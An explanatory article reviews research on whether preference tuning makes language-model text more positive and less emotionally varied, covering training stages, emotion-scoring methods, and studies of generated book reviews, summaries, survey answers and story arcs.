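# Positivity bias and narrowed emotional range in text from preference-tuned language models

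## How assistants are trained and how emotion in text is scored

Positivity bias in language model text means that the expressed emotion is more pleasant on average than in some stated comparison text. Emotional range means the spread of emotions across texts, or across repeated samples from one model. The two come up together because readers of AI-written fiction, reviews and summaries often complain that the prose is cheerful in much the same way every time. One suspected cause is the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Testing this requires knowing what the tuning consists of and being careful about what an emotion score measures.

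### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A base model produces a plausible continuation of whatever it receives, such as the opening of a bleak story or half a recipe. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions in the style of an exam paper. All later training is called post-training and usually has three stages.

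The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model on the pairs, using the same next-token objective as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this process for a model called OLMo 2. Because SFT trains the model to give high probability to each token of the example response, the model learns mannerisms as well as content. In one version of the OLMo 2 data, the developers removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, because training on them had led the model to invent a cutoff of its own and to preface answers with "As an AI language model".

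Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model towards responses that judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the assistant then trains against the reward model's scores. The standard reward model ties the chance that response A beats response B to the difference between their scores:

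$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with its scores for other responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods reward whatever distinguishes the responses that judges like from those they like less, which can include tone.

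The last stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the output and rewards correctness, such as a right final answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. In principle, RLVR does not affect the mood of the text.

In practice, developers sometimes build preference pairs without human raters, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a useful case because its developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. For many prompts, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the large model's answer would be better. For others, a GPT model judged several responses and the developers used the worst as the rejected one. Larger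 models write longer answers and GPT judges tend to prefer longer answers, so models tuned on these pairs became wordy, and the developers limited the length gap between paired chat responses to 100 tokens. If the larger model also writes more warmly than the smaller one, tuning on such pairs would make models warmer too.

The RLVR stage, though named for verifiable rewards, also includes prompts whose responses can't be fully verified. In the reinforcement-learning mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version, 49,950 of the 171,950 prompts (about 29%) are general chat. A language model scores the responses to these prompts from 0 to 1 for quality, sometimes with a reference answer, so the scores can depend partly on subjective judgment.

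Even the order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models through post-training, lists SFT, DPO and then RLVR for OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT. An effect of DPO measured in one family is its effect on a model already shaped by the earlier stages, so it may not carry over to a family with a different order.

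### Valence, arousal and word lists

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its position on a few dimensions instead of by name. This practice goes back to the 1950s, when Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales between opposites and found that three dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) explains that theorists of emotion now use the closely related dimensions of valence, arousal and dominance. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how intense or activated it is, from calm to excited. Dominance is how much control a person feels, and it plays little part in the debate about assistants.

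On scales with a midpoint of zero, *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment a valence of 0.75 and an arousal of 0.22, and sadness a valence of −0.896 and an arousal of −0.424. When a story moves from fury to gloom, its arousal falls but its valence hardly changes, so a measure of valence alone would miss the shift. The two dimensions are still related in ordinary vocabulary. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) reports a V-shaped relation in its word list, where very positive and very negative words tend to have high arousal and calm words are near the middle of the valence scale. Replacing strong words with mild ones will therefore usually lower arousal and bring valence closer to neutral.

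That word list is the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon (NRC-VAD), which covers about 20,000 English words. Its makers used best-worst scaling: annotators saw four words at a time and picked the one highest and the one lowest on a given dimension, and the pooled choices became scores from 0 to 1. Smaller lists exist for the same purpose. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) includes several, down to the Affective Norms for English Words with about 1,000 entries. Scoring a text with any of them is a matter of averaging:

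$$V(\text{text}) = \sum_{w} f_w \, v_w$$

Here $v_w$ is the listed score of word $w$, and $f_w$ is that word's share of the words in the text.

The invented sentence "I've never been well; hopefully, soon" shows how the method works. In *Reply to Garcia et al*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) print ratings for all six words from their own list, on a scale from 1 (most negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most positive): "I've" 5.02, "never" 3.34, "been" 5.04, "well" 6.68, "hopefully" 6.84 and "soon" 6.34. The mean is 5.54, mildly positive. The first half, "I've never been well", averages 5.02, so a statement of lifelong illness scores the same as the word "it". The low score of "never" and the high score of "well" cancel out because the average ignores that "never" reverses the meaning of "well".

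This weakness also affects ordinary text. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted words in reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, research papers and consumer goods, and found that even negative reviews contain more positive words than negative words. Phrases such as "not great" are part of the reason, but only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews came directly after a negation, so a simple correction for negation would not fix the count. Sentence classifiers run on the same reviews labelled 65.2% of the sentences containing positive words as negative overall. People use positive words to complain in many ways, such as "I was excited to try this place", and a word list still scores those words as positive.

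Word lists do better on long texts, where individual errors can average out. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, traced the mood of whole novels through 10,000-word windows and discarded every word rated between 3 and 7 to sharpen the signal. That rule would leave no words to score in the invented sentence.

### Classifiers with two labels and with 28

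A classifier processes the whole sentence, so it can in principle handle "never been well". The common two-way classifier is DistilBERT, a compact version of the BERT language model, trained on SST-2. SST-2 is the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes. The classifier returns a probability that the text is positive and assigns the rest to negative, with no neutral label.

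The invented sentence could therefore be scored as positive or negative, depending on whether the illness or the hope has more influence on the classifier's output. A score of 0.5 would mean that the classifier gave both labels equal probability, not that the sentence lacked emotion. Likewise, a score of 0.99 means that the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 99%, but it doesn't measure how happy the text is. The meaning of a score also depends on the classifier's training data. If it was trained on film reviews, "positive" means that the critic approved, and even "harrowing" can be praise. A story has no critic in it, so the score for a paragraph of neutral description in a novel is hard to interpret.

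The variance of scores from two-way classifiers can also mislead as a measure of emotional range, because it depends on the mean. These classifiers tend to return values close to 0 or 1. If a share $m$ of the texts scores near 1 and the rest near 0, the mean is about $m$ and the variance is about $m(1-m)$. The variance is therefore 0.25 when half the texts are positive and 0.09 when nine in ten are. Once the mean is above one half, any further rise lowers the variance, so a study that reports both a higher mean and a narrower spread in such scores has not made two independent findings.

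Finer labels avoid some of these problems. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters label 58,009 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or as neutral. A classifier trained on this data gives a sentence a score for each of the 28 labels. *ISBC* (2026) gives the usual grouping of twelve positive emotions, eleven negative and four ambiguous (confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise). Anyone who computes a positivity score from GoEmotions has to decide how to treat the four ambiguous emotions, which are common in fiction.

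The most likely single label for the invented sentence is perhaps optimism, since "hopefully" is among the words most strongly tied to that label in the data, but sadness and disappointment are also candidates. Many studies keep only the top label, so they record the emotion in only one half of the sentence. A word list can therefore score the same six words as mildly positive, a two-way classifier as negative (or positive, with high confidence), and a 28-label classifier as optimistic.

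Accuracy is uneven across labels. Demszky and colleagues reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the classifier finds. Their model averaged 0.46. It scored 0.86 on gratitude, which people tend to express with the word "thanks", but 0.51 on optimism, 0.15 on relief and zero on grief. Much of this difference comes from how few training examples some labels have. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 36,308 single-label training comments, of which 12,823 are neutral and 39 are grief. Broader categories are more reliable, and the average F1 rose to 0.69 when the only choices were positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

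Claims about flat prose often depend on the neutral label, so it needs special caution. Demszky and colleagues told raters to choose neutral when they were not certain about any emotion, so the label in the training data covers both comments with no feeling and comments whose feeling was hard to name. They also found that raters agreed least on emotions with few tell-tale words, such as grief and nervousness, and suggested that these emotions need more context. Literary fiction often implies emotion without naming it. A sentence in which a widow lays the table for two conveys grief, but a classifier trained on short forum comments could reasonably label it neutral. A rise in the share of text labelled neutral may therefore reflect less emotion or less explicit emotion.

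Researchers can reduce the mismatch between the forum comments a classifier was trained on and the fiction it scores. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrained a GoEmotions classifier on 10,000 sentences of literary prose before applying it to story continuations. They also checked how much its errors could distort their comparisons.

### A higher average, more neutrality, less variety

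The complaint that AI prose is flat and cheerful combines three claims that can be true or false independently: average valence rises, the text becomes less emotional, with more sentences of neutral narration, and samples become more alike, whatever their mood.

A drift to neutral also moves the average, in a direction that depends on the starting point. If valence runs from −1 to 1 and a set of grim stories averages −0.4, halving every score raises the average to −0.2. By the usual definition the stories have become more positive, although their characters are no happier. Wedding speeches that average 0.6 would fall to 0.3 under the same change and count as more negative. A study of crime fiction and a study of product reviews could therefore report opposite changes in positivity when the underlying change was the same.

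For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean and the variance are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad\qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Language models add a complication, since variety can come from two places. A model may give different answers when it receives the same prompt again, and it may give different answers to different prompts. With $P$ prompts, an equal number of samples for each, and $\bar{x}_p$ and $s_p^2$ for the mean and variance within prompt $p$, the total splits exactly in two:

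$$s^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} s_p^2}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} (\bar{x}_p - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The table applies this to invented valence scores for four stories, two written from a prompt about a funeral and two from a prompt about a wedding.

| Case | Funeral | Wedding | Mean | Within | Between | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
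| Starting set | −0.6, −0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Every score 0.3 higher | −0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Every score halved | −0.3, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One answer per prompt | −0.4, −0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Prompt makes no difference | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Adding 0.3 to every emotion score raises the mean but doesn't change the spread, so it produces positivity bias without narrowing the range. If the scores average zero, halving them narrows the range without adding positivity bias. The variance falls by three quarters but the mean stays at zero, so comparing only the averages would not detect the change.

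The split is needed because the last two rows have different faults. In "one answer per prompt", the total variance drops only from 0.20 to 0.16, even though a user who asks twice for a funeral story gets the same mood both times. In the final row, a user who asks twice sees as much variety as in the starting set, but the funeral stories are no sadder than the wedding stories. Li and colleagues drew five continuations from every story opening for a similar reason. Variation among the five is a property of the model alone, whereas variation across stories also reflects how far the model follows the differences between their openings.

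Labels have no mean, so for them researchers use Shannon entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the sentences carries label $k$,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

with the result in bits. Sentences split evenly among sadness, anger, joy and neutral have an entropy of 2 bits. If 70% are neutral and the other three labels have 10% each, it falls to about 1.36 bits. It would fall to exactly the same figure if 70% were joy. Entropy registers that the labels have bunched up and carries no information about where, so a drift to neutral and a flood of cheerfulness can look identical until someone reads off the shares.

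Pooling sentences from several samples can also hide a lack of variety between them. If ten stories each move from fear to relief to joy in the same order and proportions, their pooled sentences have high entropy because each story contains all three emotions, even though the emotional pattern never varies from one story to the next.

### What the text is compared with

Positivity bias is measured against a comparison text, and the choice of that text can determine whether a model appears biased. Human language is not itself neutral. In 1969, Jerry Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that people everywhere use positive words more than negative ones. *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011) found a clear positive lean among more than 10,000 of the most frequent English words.

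Dodds and colleagues then extended the test to 24 bodies of text in ten languages, publishing the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015. They took the most common words from books, news, social media, subtitles, song lyrics and the web, and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel. They collected 50 ratings per word, about five million in all. The median word scored above the neutral score of 5 in all 24 bodies of text, and this positive bias barely depended on how common a word was.

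David Garcia and colleagues objected that the survey itself might have produced the result, for instance because the cartoon faces marking its scale could have nudged ratings upwards. Dodds and colleagues replied that a general upward bias should also have raised the scores for "the" and "of", which were 4.98 and 4.94, and that the medians for words shared with a rival survey differed by only 0.07. This answers the objection about the faces fairly well. However, people who rate a word out of context may assume its nicest meaning, a possibility that Aithal and Tan credit to one of their reviewers and that the reply does not address. If so, part of the positive lean comes from rating words in isolation and not from how people use them.

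The finding is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns words, and the paper states that it does not make every text positive. By the paper's own measure, *Moby Dick* drops below neutral in places and ends low. The finding still matters for scoring assistants because, on the figures in the reply, the 5,000 most common words in English-language Google Books average about 5.5. The invented sentence about illness, at 5.54, is therefore no more cheerful than the ordinary vocabulary of books. An assistant whose prose averaged 5.5 would score above the neutral point but show no bias relative to that vocabulary.

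Base models learn from text with a similar positive lean. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier over 10 million documents from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, and found that most were neutral or happy, with a long tail of other emotions. Some of an assistant's cheerfulness may therefore come from pretraining.

Kinds of human writing also differ from one another. Li and colleagues measured what they call affective charge, the share of sentences that their classifier labels as surprise, curiosity or conflict. In the human-written parts of the stories, it was 41.0% for fiction from *The New Yorker*, 26.5% for stories that recruited writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 23.2% for stories from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The same model, if it scored 25%, would look much less charged than *The New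 Yorker* but slightly more charged than StoryStar.

To isolate the effect of tuning, it is better to compare an assistant with the base model it came from, on the same prompts and with the same settings, than with human text. The gap between assistant and human text also reflects the base model's training data, the wording of the prompt, the length of the output and the sampling settings that control how often unlikely words are chosen. Human text is still useful for testing whether tuning moves the output towards human writing or away from it, because a base model's text can score higher or lower than human text.

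Even in the better design, base and tuned models receive different prompts, a flaw that is hard to remove. A base model receives only the opening of a story, while a tuned model receives an instruction to continue the story, in the chat format it was trained on. Some of the difference between their outputs may come from the instruction. Li and colleagues therefore treat the change from base model to SFT as a combined effect of training and prompt format, and they ran a control in which the base model received the instruction as plain text. Comparisons among the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints avoid this problem because all three receive the prompt in the same form.

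## Whether preference tuning makes the average text more positive

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of plain and preference-tuned models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They gave models the start of a sentence about a member of a racial or religious group, such as "The Atheist man was very", and scored the sentiment of the completions. The RLHF models wrote much more positive completions than the plain language models, and sentiment improved towards every group. It was less clear whether the differences between groups had changed.

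Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained its models only with context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as if a fixed prompt came before every conversation. It did not use SFT on example responses, so most of the difference in this comparison should come from RLHF.

This result comes from a narrow test. Each prompt asked for help finishing a sentence and began the assistant's reply with "Sure thing", leaving the model to continue. A tuned model has learned how such an assistant continues, so the friendly start may raise its scores more than a plain model's. The subject, religious groups, also matters. Crowdworkers spent part of the data collection trying to provoke toxic language, and the reward model was trained on their judgments. That training was meant to remove hostile remarks about such groups, so the higher average could come from fewer insults, without any added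 warmth elsewhere.

The classifier was the two-label DistilBERT model trained on film reviews, and it made at least one mistake. It gave a score of almost zero to a completion that described the atheist man as sceptical of religious dogma and keen to base his ethics on reason and observation. Bai and colleagues called that score questionable and suspected that the classifier's limits explained some of the pattern across groups.

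### Ten reviews for each of 742 books

Book reviews are a better test, because readers disagree about books and nobody trains a model to avoid disliking a novel. For *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) used reader reviews from Goodreads. They kept the 742 books that had English titles and between 1,000 and 2,500 reviews, a range chosen so that the models would probably know the books. For each book, they sampled ten human reviews of 300 to 700 words.

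They then asked each of five models for ten reviews of every book, with the prompt "Write a personalized review of the book titled" followed by the title. They used a second prompt to request the review in the voice of one of ten celebrities, including Margaret Atwood and David Attenborough. To remove garbled output, they discarded any review with a perplexity above 20 (perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model).

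The same DistilBERT classifier labelled each review positive (1) or negative (0). Wu and colleagues calculated the mean and entropy of these labels for each book. They also measured the entropy of each book's topics, and the number and spread of different words across all the reviews. The main sentiment result is the share of books whose mean label was above 0.95.

| Source of reviews | Training after pretraining | Books with mean above 0.95 |
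|---|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | none | 5.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | SFT and RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's post-training | 100% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's post-training | 100% |

With ten reviews per book, each labeled positive or negative, the highest mean below 1 is 0.9, so a mean above 0.95 requires every review to be positive. This happened for about one book in 36 with human reviews and about four in five with reviews by Llama-2-13b-chat.

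The shares of books with ten positive reviews also limit what the overall averages can be. If every review by the base model had the same chance $q$ of being positive, its share would be $q^{10}$, and a share of 0.059 would give a $q$ of about 0.75. In fact the chance varies between books, which produces more unanimously positive books for the same average, so the base model's average must be lower than 75%. The chat model's average must be at least 82%, because its unanimously positive books alone contribute that much. Tuning therefore raised the share of positive reviews by at least seven percentage points, and probably by much more.

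The comparison between the two Llama models is stronger evidence than the comparison with Goodreads, because the models share an architecture and pretraining data. The base model's figure was also close to the human one, which suggests that little of the chat model's praise came from pretraining. The perplexity filter may have distorted the results by removing more of the base model's reviews, since base models tend to ramble more at high temperatures. But a book's reviews are more likely to be unanimous when fewer remain, so heavy filtering should have made the base model look more positive than it was.

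It is less certain how much of the rise comes from RLHF. Wu and colleagues concluded that RLHF hurts diversity the most, because Vicuna, which had only SFT, fell between the base and chat models. However, Vicuna and Llama-2-13b-chat had different SFT data. Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, which was itself preference-tuned, so some of Vicuna's positivity may come from ChatGPT's preference tuning. The study is therefore stronger evidence about post-training as a whole than about any single stage.

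### What the entropy of one book's reviews adds

The ten reviews of a book all answer the same prompt, so their entropy measures how much the verdict varies when a user asks again. A figure pooled across prompts can hide this variation. The entropy is 1 bit if five of the ten reviews are positive, 0.47 bits if nine are, and zero if all ten agree. At least 82.1% of books had zero entropy in the chat model's reviews. For the base model, only 5.9% of books received ten positive reviews, but the share with zero entropy could be higher because ten negative reviews would also give zero.

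With only two labels, entropy, like variance, depends only on the mean, so the two sentiment measures amount to one finding. The narrow range of the chat model's means across books is a separate finding. Human reviewers' averages ran from near 0 to 1, whereas the chat model's were mostly above 0.85, so its verdict depended little on which book it was reviewing.

Topics and vocabulary provide separate evidence, because a text's average positivity doesn't determine them. The base model covered more topics per book than the chat model. The chat model also wrote less about a group of topics marked by words such as "killed" and "killer". This drop was weaker in the base model, and Wu and colleagues suspected that it was due to RLHF. The human reviews contained 85,334 different words, compared with 33,908 for the chat model at a temperature of 1.2, the most varied setting compared. Some of this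 difference in vocabulary may be due to length, since the models had to stop at 500 tokens and many of the human reviews were longer.

### Does a request for a review ask for praise?

A sceptic could say that the models did what the user wanted. Someone who asks an assistant to review a popular novel may want copy for a blog or a bookshop, and the assistant has no bad reading experience of its own to report. On this view, the chat model has learned what people usually mean by the request, and its praise is weak evidence of its general tone.

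In the version of the study published in 2025, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-13b-chat for explicitly negative reviews, and every book's mean sentiment fell into the lowest band, at or below 0.35. Asking for positive or neutral reviews also steered the sentiment effectively. So the chat model can write a hostile review but defaults to praise when the prompt takes no side, which is consistent with part of the sceptic's view.

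Other prompts fit the sceptic's view less well. Asking for a "critical" review produced the most varied sentiment of any wording, yet a large gap from the human reviews remained, for GPT-4 as well. So did asking for reviews by ten kinds of reader, from a teenage fantasy enthusiast to a critical literature professor, which did no better than naming celebrities. A user who asks for a range of readers has made it fairly clear that unbroken praise isn't wanted. (Changing the sampling settings didn't close the gap either.)

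In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama models on 360 Goodreads reviews of 72 books published after October 2023. Each review was the reply to a plain request for a review, to teach the models that such a request calls for whatever a Goodreads reader would write. The base model became slightly more positive but stayed close to the human distribution. The chat model became less positive, but its reviews still leaned well towards praise. If it had praised books only because it guessed that users wanted praise, one might expect the new examples to correct that guess. However, the fine-tuning used few examples and changed the weights only slightly, so the model could have kept making the same guess.

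The sceptic's point is therefore partly right for reviews and weaker elsewhere. Nobody asked Anthropic's models to be kind about the people they wrote about. Still, both the praise and the kindness could come from separately learned rules for particular situations. To show a general shift in tone, a study needs a task in which the material already determines the mood of the answer.

### Summaries that become more neutral

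A faithful summary of an angry post should sound somewhat angry. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They compared the SFT versions with versions tuned further by RLHF or DPO, using only source texts with a clearly positive or negative tone.

The summaries became emotionally flatter after preference tuning. The variance of their sentiment scores was 0.210 after SFT, between 0.141 and 0.168 after DPO, and between 0.073 and 0.184 after RLHF, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. In a small check with 50 pairs, three human judges also found the RLHF summaries more neutral than the SFT ones. A typical change was to replace a phrase like "deeply concerning" with a plain statement of fact.

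This is a drift towards neutral, which can raise or lower the average. Krasitskii and colleagues measured the spread of sentiment, so their result doesn't show which way the average moved. But it is evidence against the idea that tuning makes every text more positive by the same amount, since that wouldn't have changed the spread.

The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The headline reduction of 30–40% for RLHF matches only the middle of three KL settings, and the other two give about 12% and 65%. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the reduction to the KL penalty, which is odd because that penalty keeps the tuned model close to the SFT model, whose summaries had more variance. A stronger penalty should have preserved the emotion, but they report the opposite.

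An earlier paper by the same group, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), found lower sentiment variance in RLHF summaries than in the source texts in all eight languages tested. In English it fell from 0.72 to 0.54, and in Hungarian from 0.64 to 0.40. The comparison does not include an untuned model, and shortening a text could reduce its emotional range even without RLHF.

### Kinder answers to survey questions

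*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of recent models, tested whether they lean towards the kinder or more socially approved option when they stand in for people in surveys. The researchers gave 18 models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked them to answer 406 questions as those people. The questions came from three social surveys and a study of decisions about risk.

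The main measure puts the $N$ options of a question in order from least to most benevolent. If $F_i$ is the share of the model's answers on option $i$ and $G_i$ the share of human answers, the bias is

$$\text{BTB} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

On a question with four options, moving every answer one step towards the benevolent end would give a bias of 0.25. The average across models and categories was 0.027, or about a tenth of a step. It was higher for social desirability (0.059) and harm aversion (0.066), but the models' answers there were still only about a quarter of a step more benevolent than those of the people they imitated. The bias was small but consistent, with answers shifting towards the benevolent end in all 18 models on social desirability and in 17 on harm aversion.

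To find where the bias came from, Li, Wang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Tuning raised the bias at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of all at 32 billion, but slightly lowered it at 3 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, the bias grew with size, from near the human level at 0.6 billion parameters to clearly above it at 32 billion. However, small models follow multiple-choice instructions less reliably, and noisy answers can hide an existing bias. The same problem could affect base models, which have not been trained to answer as an assistant.

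Across families, models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had slightly less bias on average, though the relationship was weak. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the bias in all three families tested (GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4) but did not remove it.

The models also had trouble playing unkind people, which limits their range as well as shifting their average. When Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote the profiles to describe selfish respondents who tolerated harm, three models still didn't score below the human average on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion.

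All of this is indirect evidence about tone, because the models chose from options instead of writing prose. A model could answer that friends are very important and then write a bleak story about losing them. Harm aversion may make text gloomier, since warnings and caveats contain many unpleasant words. Emotional softening, the category closest to tone, had an average bias close to zero (0.001). GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, scored 0.080 on it, and the later GPT-5.1 scored −0.029. Li, Wang and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work and say they can't attribute the bias to SFT, DPO or RLHF.

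### What newer models and their base models show

Studies of more recent models tend either to measure tone without a base model or to test a base model without measuring its prose. Those that measure tone compare models with people and mostly find the models more positive, by amounts that vary considerably. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences from −1 to 1 using VADER, which combines a word list with rules for things like negation. Human sentences averaged 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o.

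*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) used the word happiness ratings of Dodds and colleagues, which run from 1 to 9. Answers by model-written personas averaged 5.99 and answers by real people 5.60. That gap is large, given that the vocabulary of ordinary English books averages about 5.5. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), simulated chats were significantly more positive than human ones, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest to the human distribution. Any of these gaps could come from pretraining, tuning or the prompt.

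Two studies included recent base models, and both found a positive bias before tuning. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge 327 research proposals that experts had already rated. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised only 19.0% of the weak proposals as weak but accepted 92.5% of the sound ones. The figures for the instruction-tuned version were 19.2% and 92.8%, so tuning had no visible effect on the optimism under the ordinary prompt. A harsher prompt pushed both models towards rejection, but the base model shifted more, accepting just 3.4% of the sound proposals compared with 17.2% for the tuned one.

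In the other study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). When the models rated each outcome on its own, eight of nine post-trained models gave more extreme ratings to gains than to equal losses, and the ninth gave mixed results. People rate gains and losses about equally strongly in the same task. The base model Llama-3.1-405b also rated gains more strongly, with fitted ratings of about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5.

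Marks and Vollberg suggest that the positive lean may come from human language, in which positive emotion words outnumber negative ones. They treat the base-model result as preliminary because it came from an earlier run with different wording, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat it. They also had no tuned version of the same model to compare it with, so tuning could still have increased the lean. A rating on a scale, like a verdict on a proposal, is also only indirect evidence of the mood of a paragraph.

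These results are consistent with the book review results if optimism in judgments and optimism in prose have different causes. They could also reflect a change in base models. Llama 2 learned from text written mostly before ChatGPT existed, whereas later web text includes a growing amount of assistant output. A base model from 2026 may have picked up some of the assistant style in pretraining, which would make it a less neutral baseline than Llama-2-13b.

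## Happy endings and missing tension in generated stories

Researchers study a story's emotional arc as well as its average valence, because the average doesn't show how the story ends. The arc is the rise and fall of mood, or of the main character's fortune, from beginning to end. A story that goes from misery to triumph can have the same average valence as one that goes from triumph to misery, but readers would call only the first one happy.

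The novelist Kurt Vonnegut popularised the idea of sorting stories by the shape of a line that tracks the hero's luck. Andrew Reagan and colleagues later searched for these shapes in 1,327 English works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. According to *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (Khan, Ahsan and Hameed, 2025), Reagan's team scored the mood of each book with a word list and grouped the resulting curves by three methods, which all supported the same six shapes. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with seven shapes.

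| Arc | Course of the hero's fortune | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | gradual rise | high |
| Riches to Rags | gradual fall | low |
| Man in a Hole | fall, rise | high |
| Double Man in a Hole | fall, rise, fall, rise | high |
| Icarus | rise, fall | low |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | high |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | low |

### GPT-4 and 819 film plots

Tian and colleagues collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent English-language films. They left out the best-known films, whose plots GPT-4 might have memorised, and changed the names in each title and opening situation. GPT-4 then wrote a new synopsis from the altered title, the opening and the genre, so every film had a human version and a GPT-4 version of about the same length. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis labelled 440 of the synopses, and three people read each one. Their agreement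 was substantial, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

GPT-4 rarely used two of the arcs in which the hero's fortunes decline. Riches to Rags accounted for 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and Oedipus for 9.3% and 1.7%. Rags to Riches was more common in GPT-4's synopses, rising from 4.4% to 13.0%. Man in a Hole was the most common arc in the human synopses, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. If the 440 synopses were split about evenly, Riches to Rags and Oedipus together made up roughly 53 of the human synopses and seven of GPT-4's. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4's exact percentages for the two arcs depend on a handful of stories.

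By these counts, GPT-4's synopses end more happily on average and are less varied, since two arcs, Man in a Hole and Rags to Riches, make up at least 63% of them.

Tian and colleagues tracked emotion within each story by having GPT-4 identify the main character and give three adjectives for that character's feelings in each sentence, such as "anxious" or "relaxed". They looked up the adjectives in the NRC-VAD word list, averaged the scores for each sentence, and then averaged the resulting curves across stories. The human synopses had lower valence and higher arousal than the generated ones, and both gaps widened from the midpoint to the end.

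The valence curve partly repeats the arc counts. If fewer stories end in ruin, average valence near the end will rise even if the other stories stay the same. The arousal curve adds information, because a happy ending can be calm or ecstatic.

### How an early climax lowers tension

The annotators also marked five turning points in each synopsis. The opening opportunity, the change of plans and the point of no return came at about the same place in GPT-4's synopses as in those written by people, but the major setback and climax came earlier in GPT-4's.

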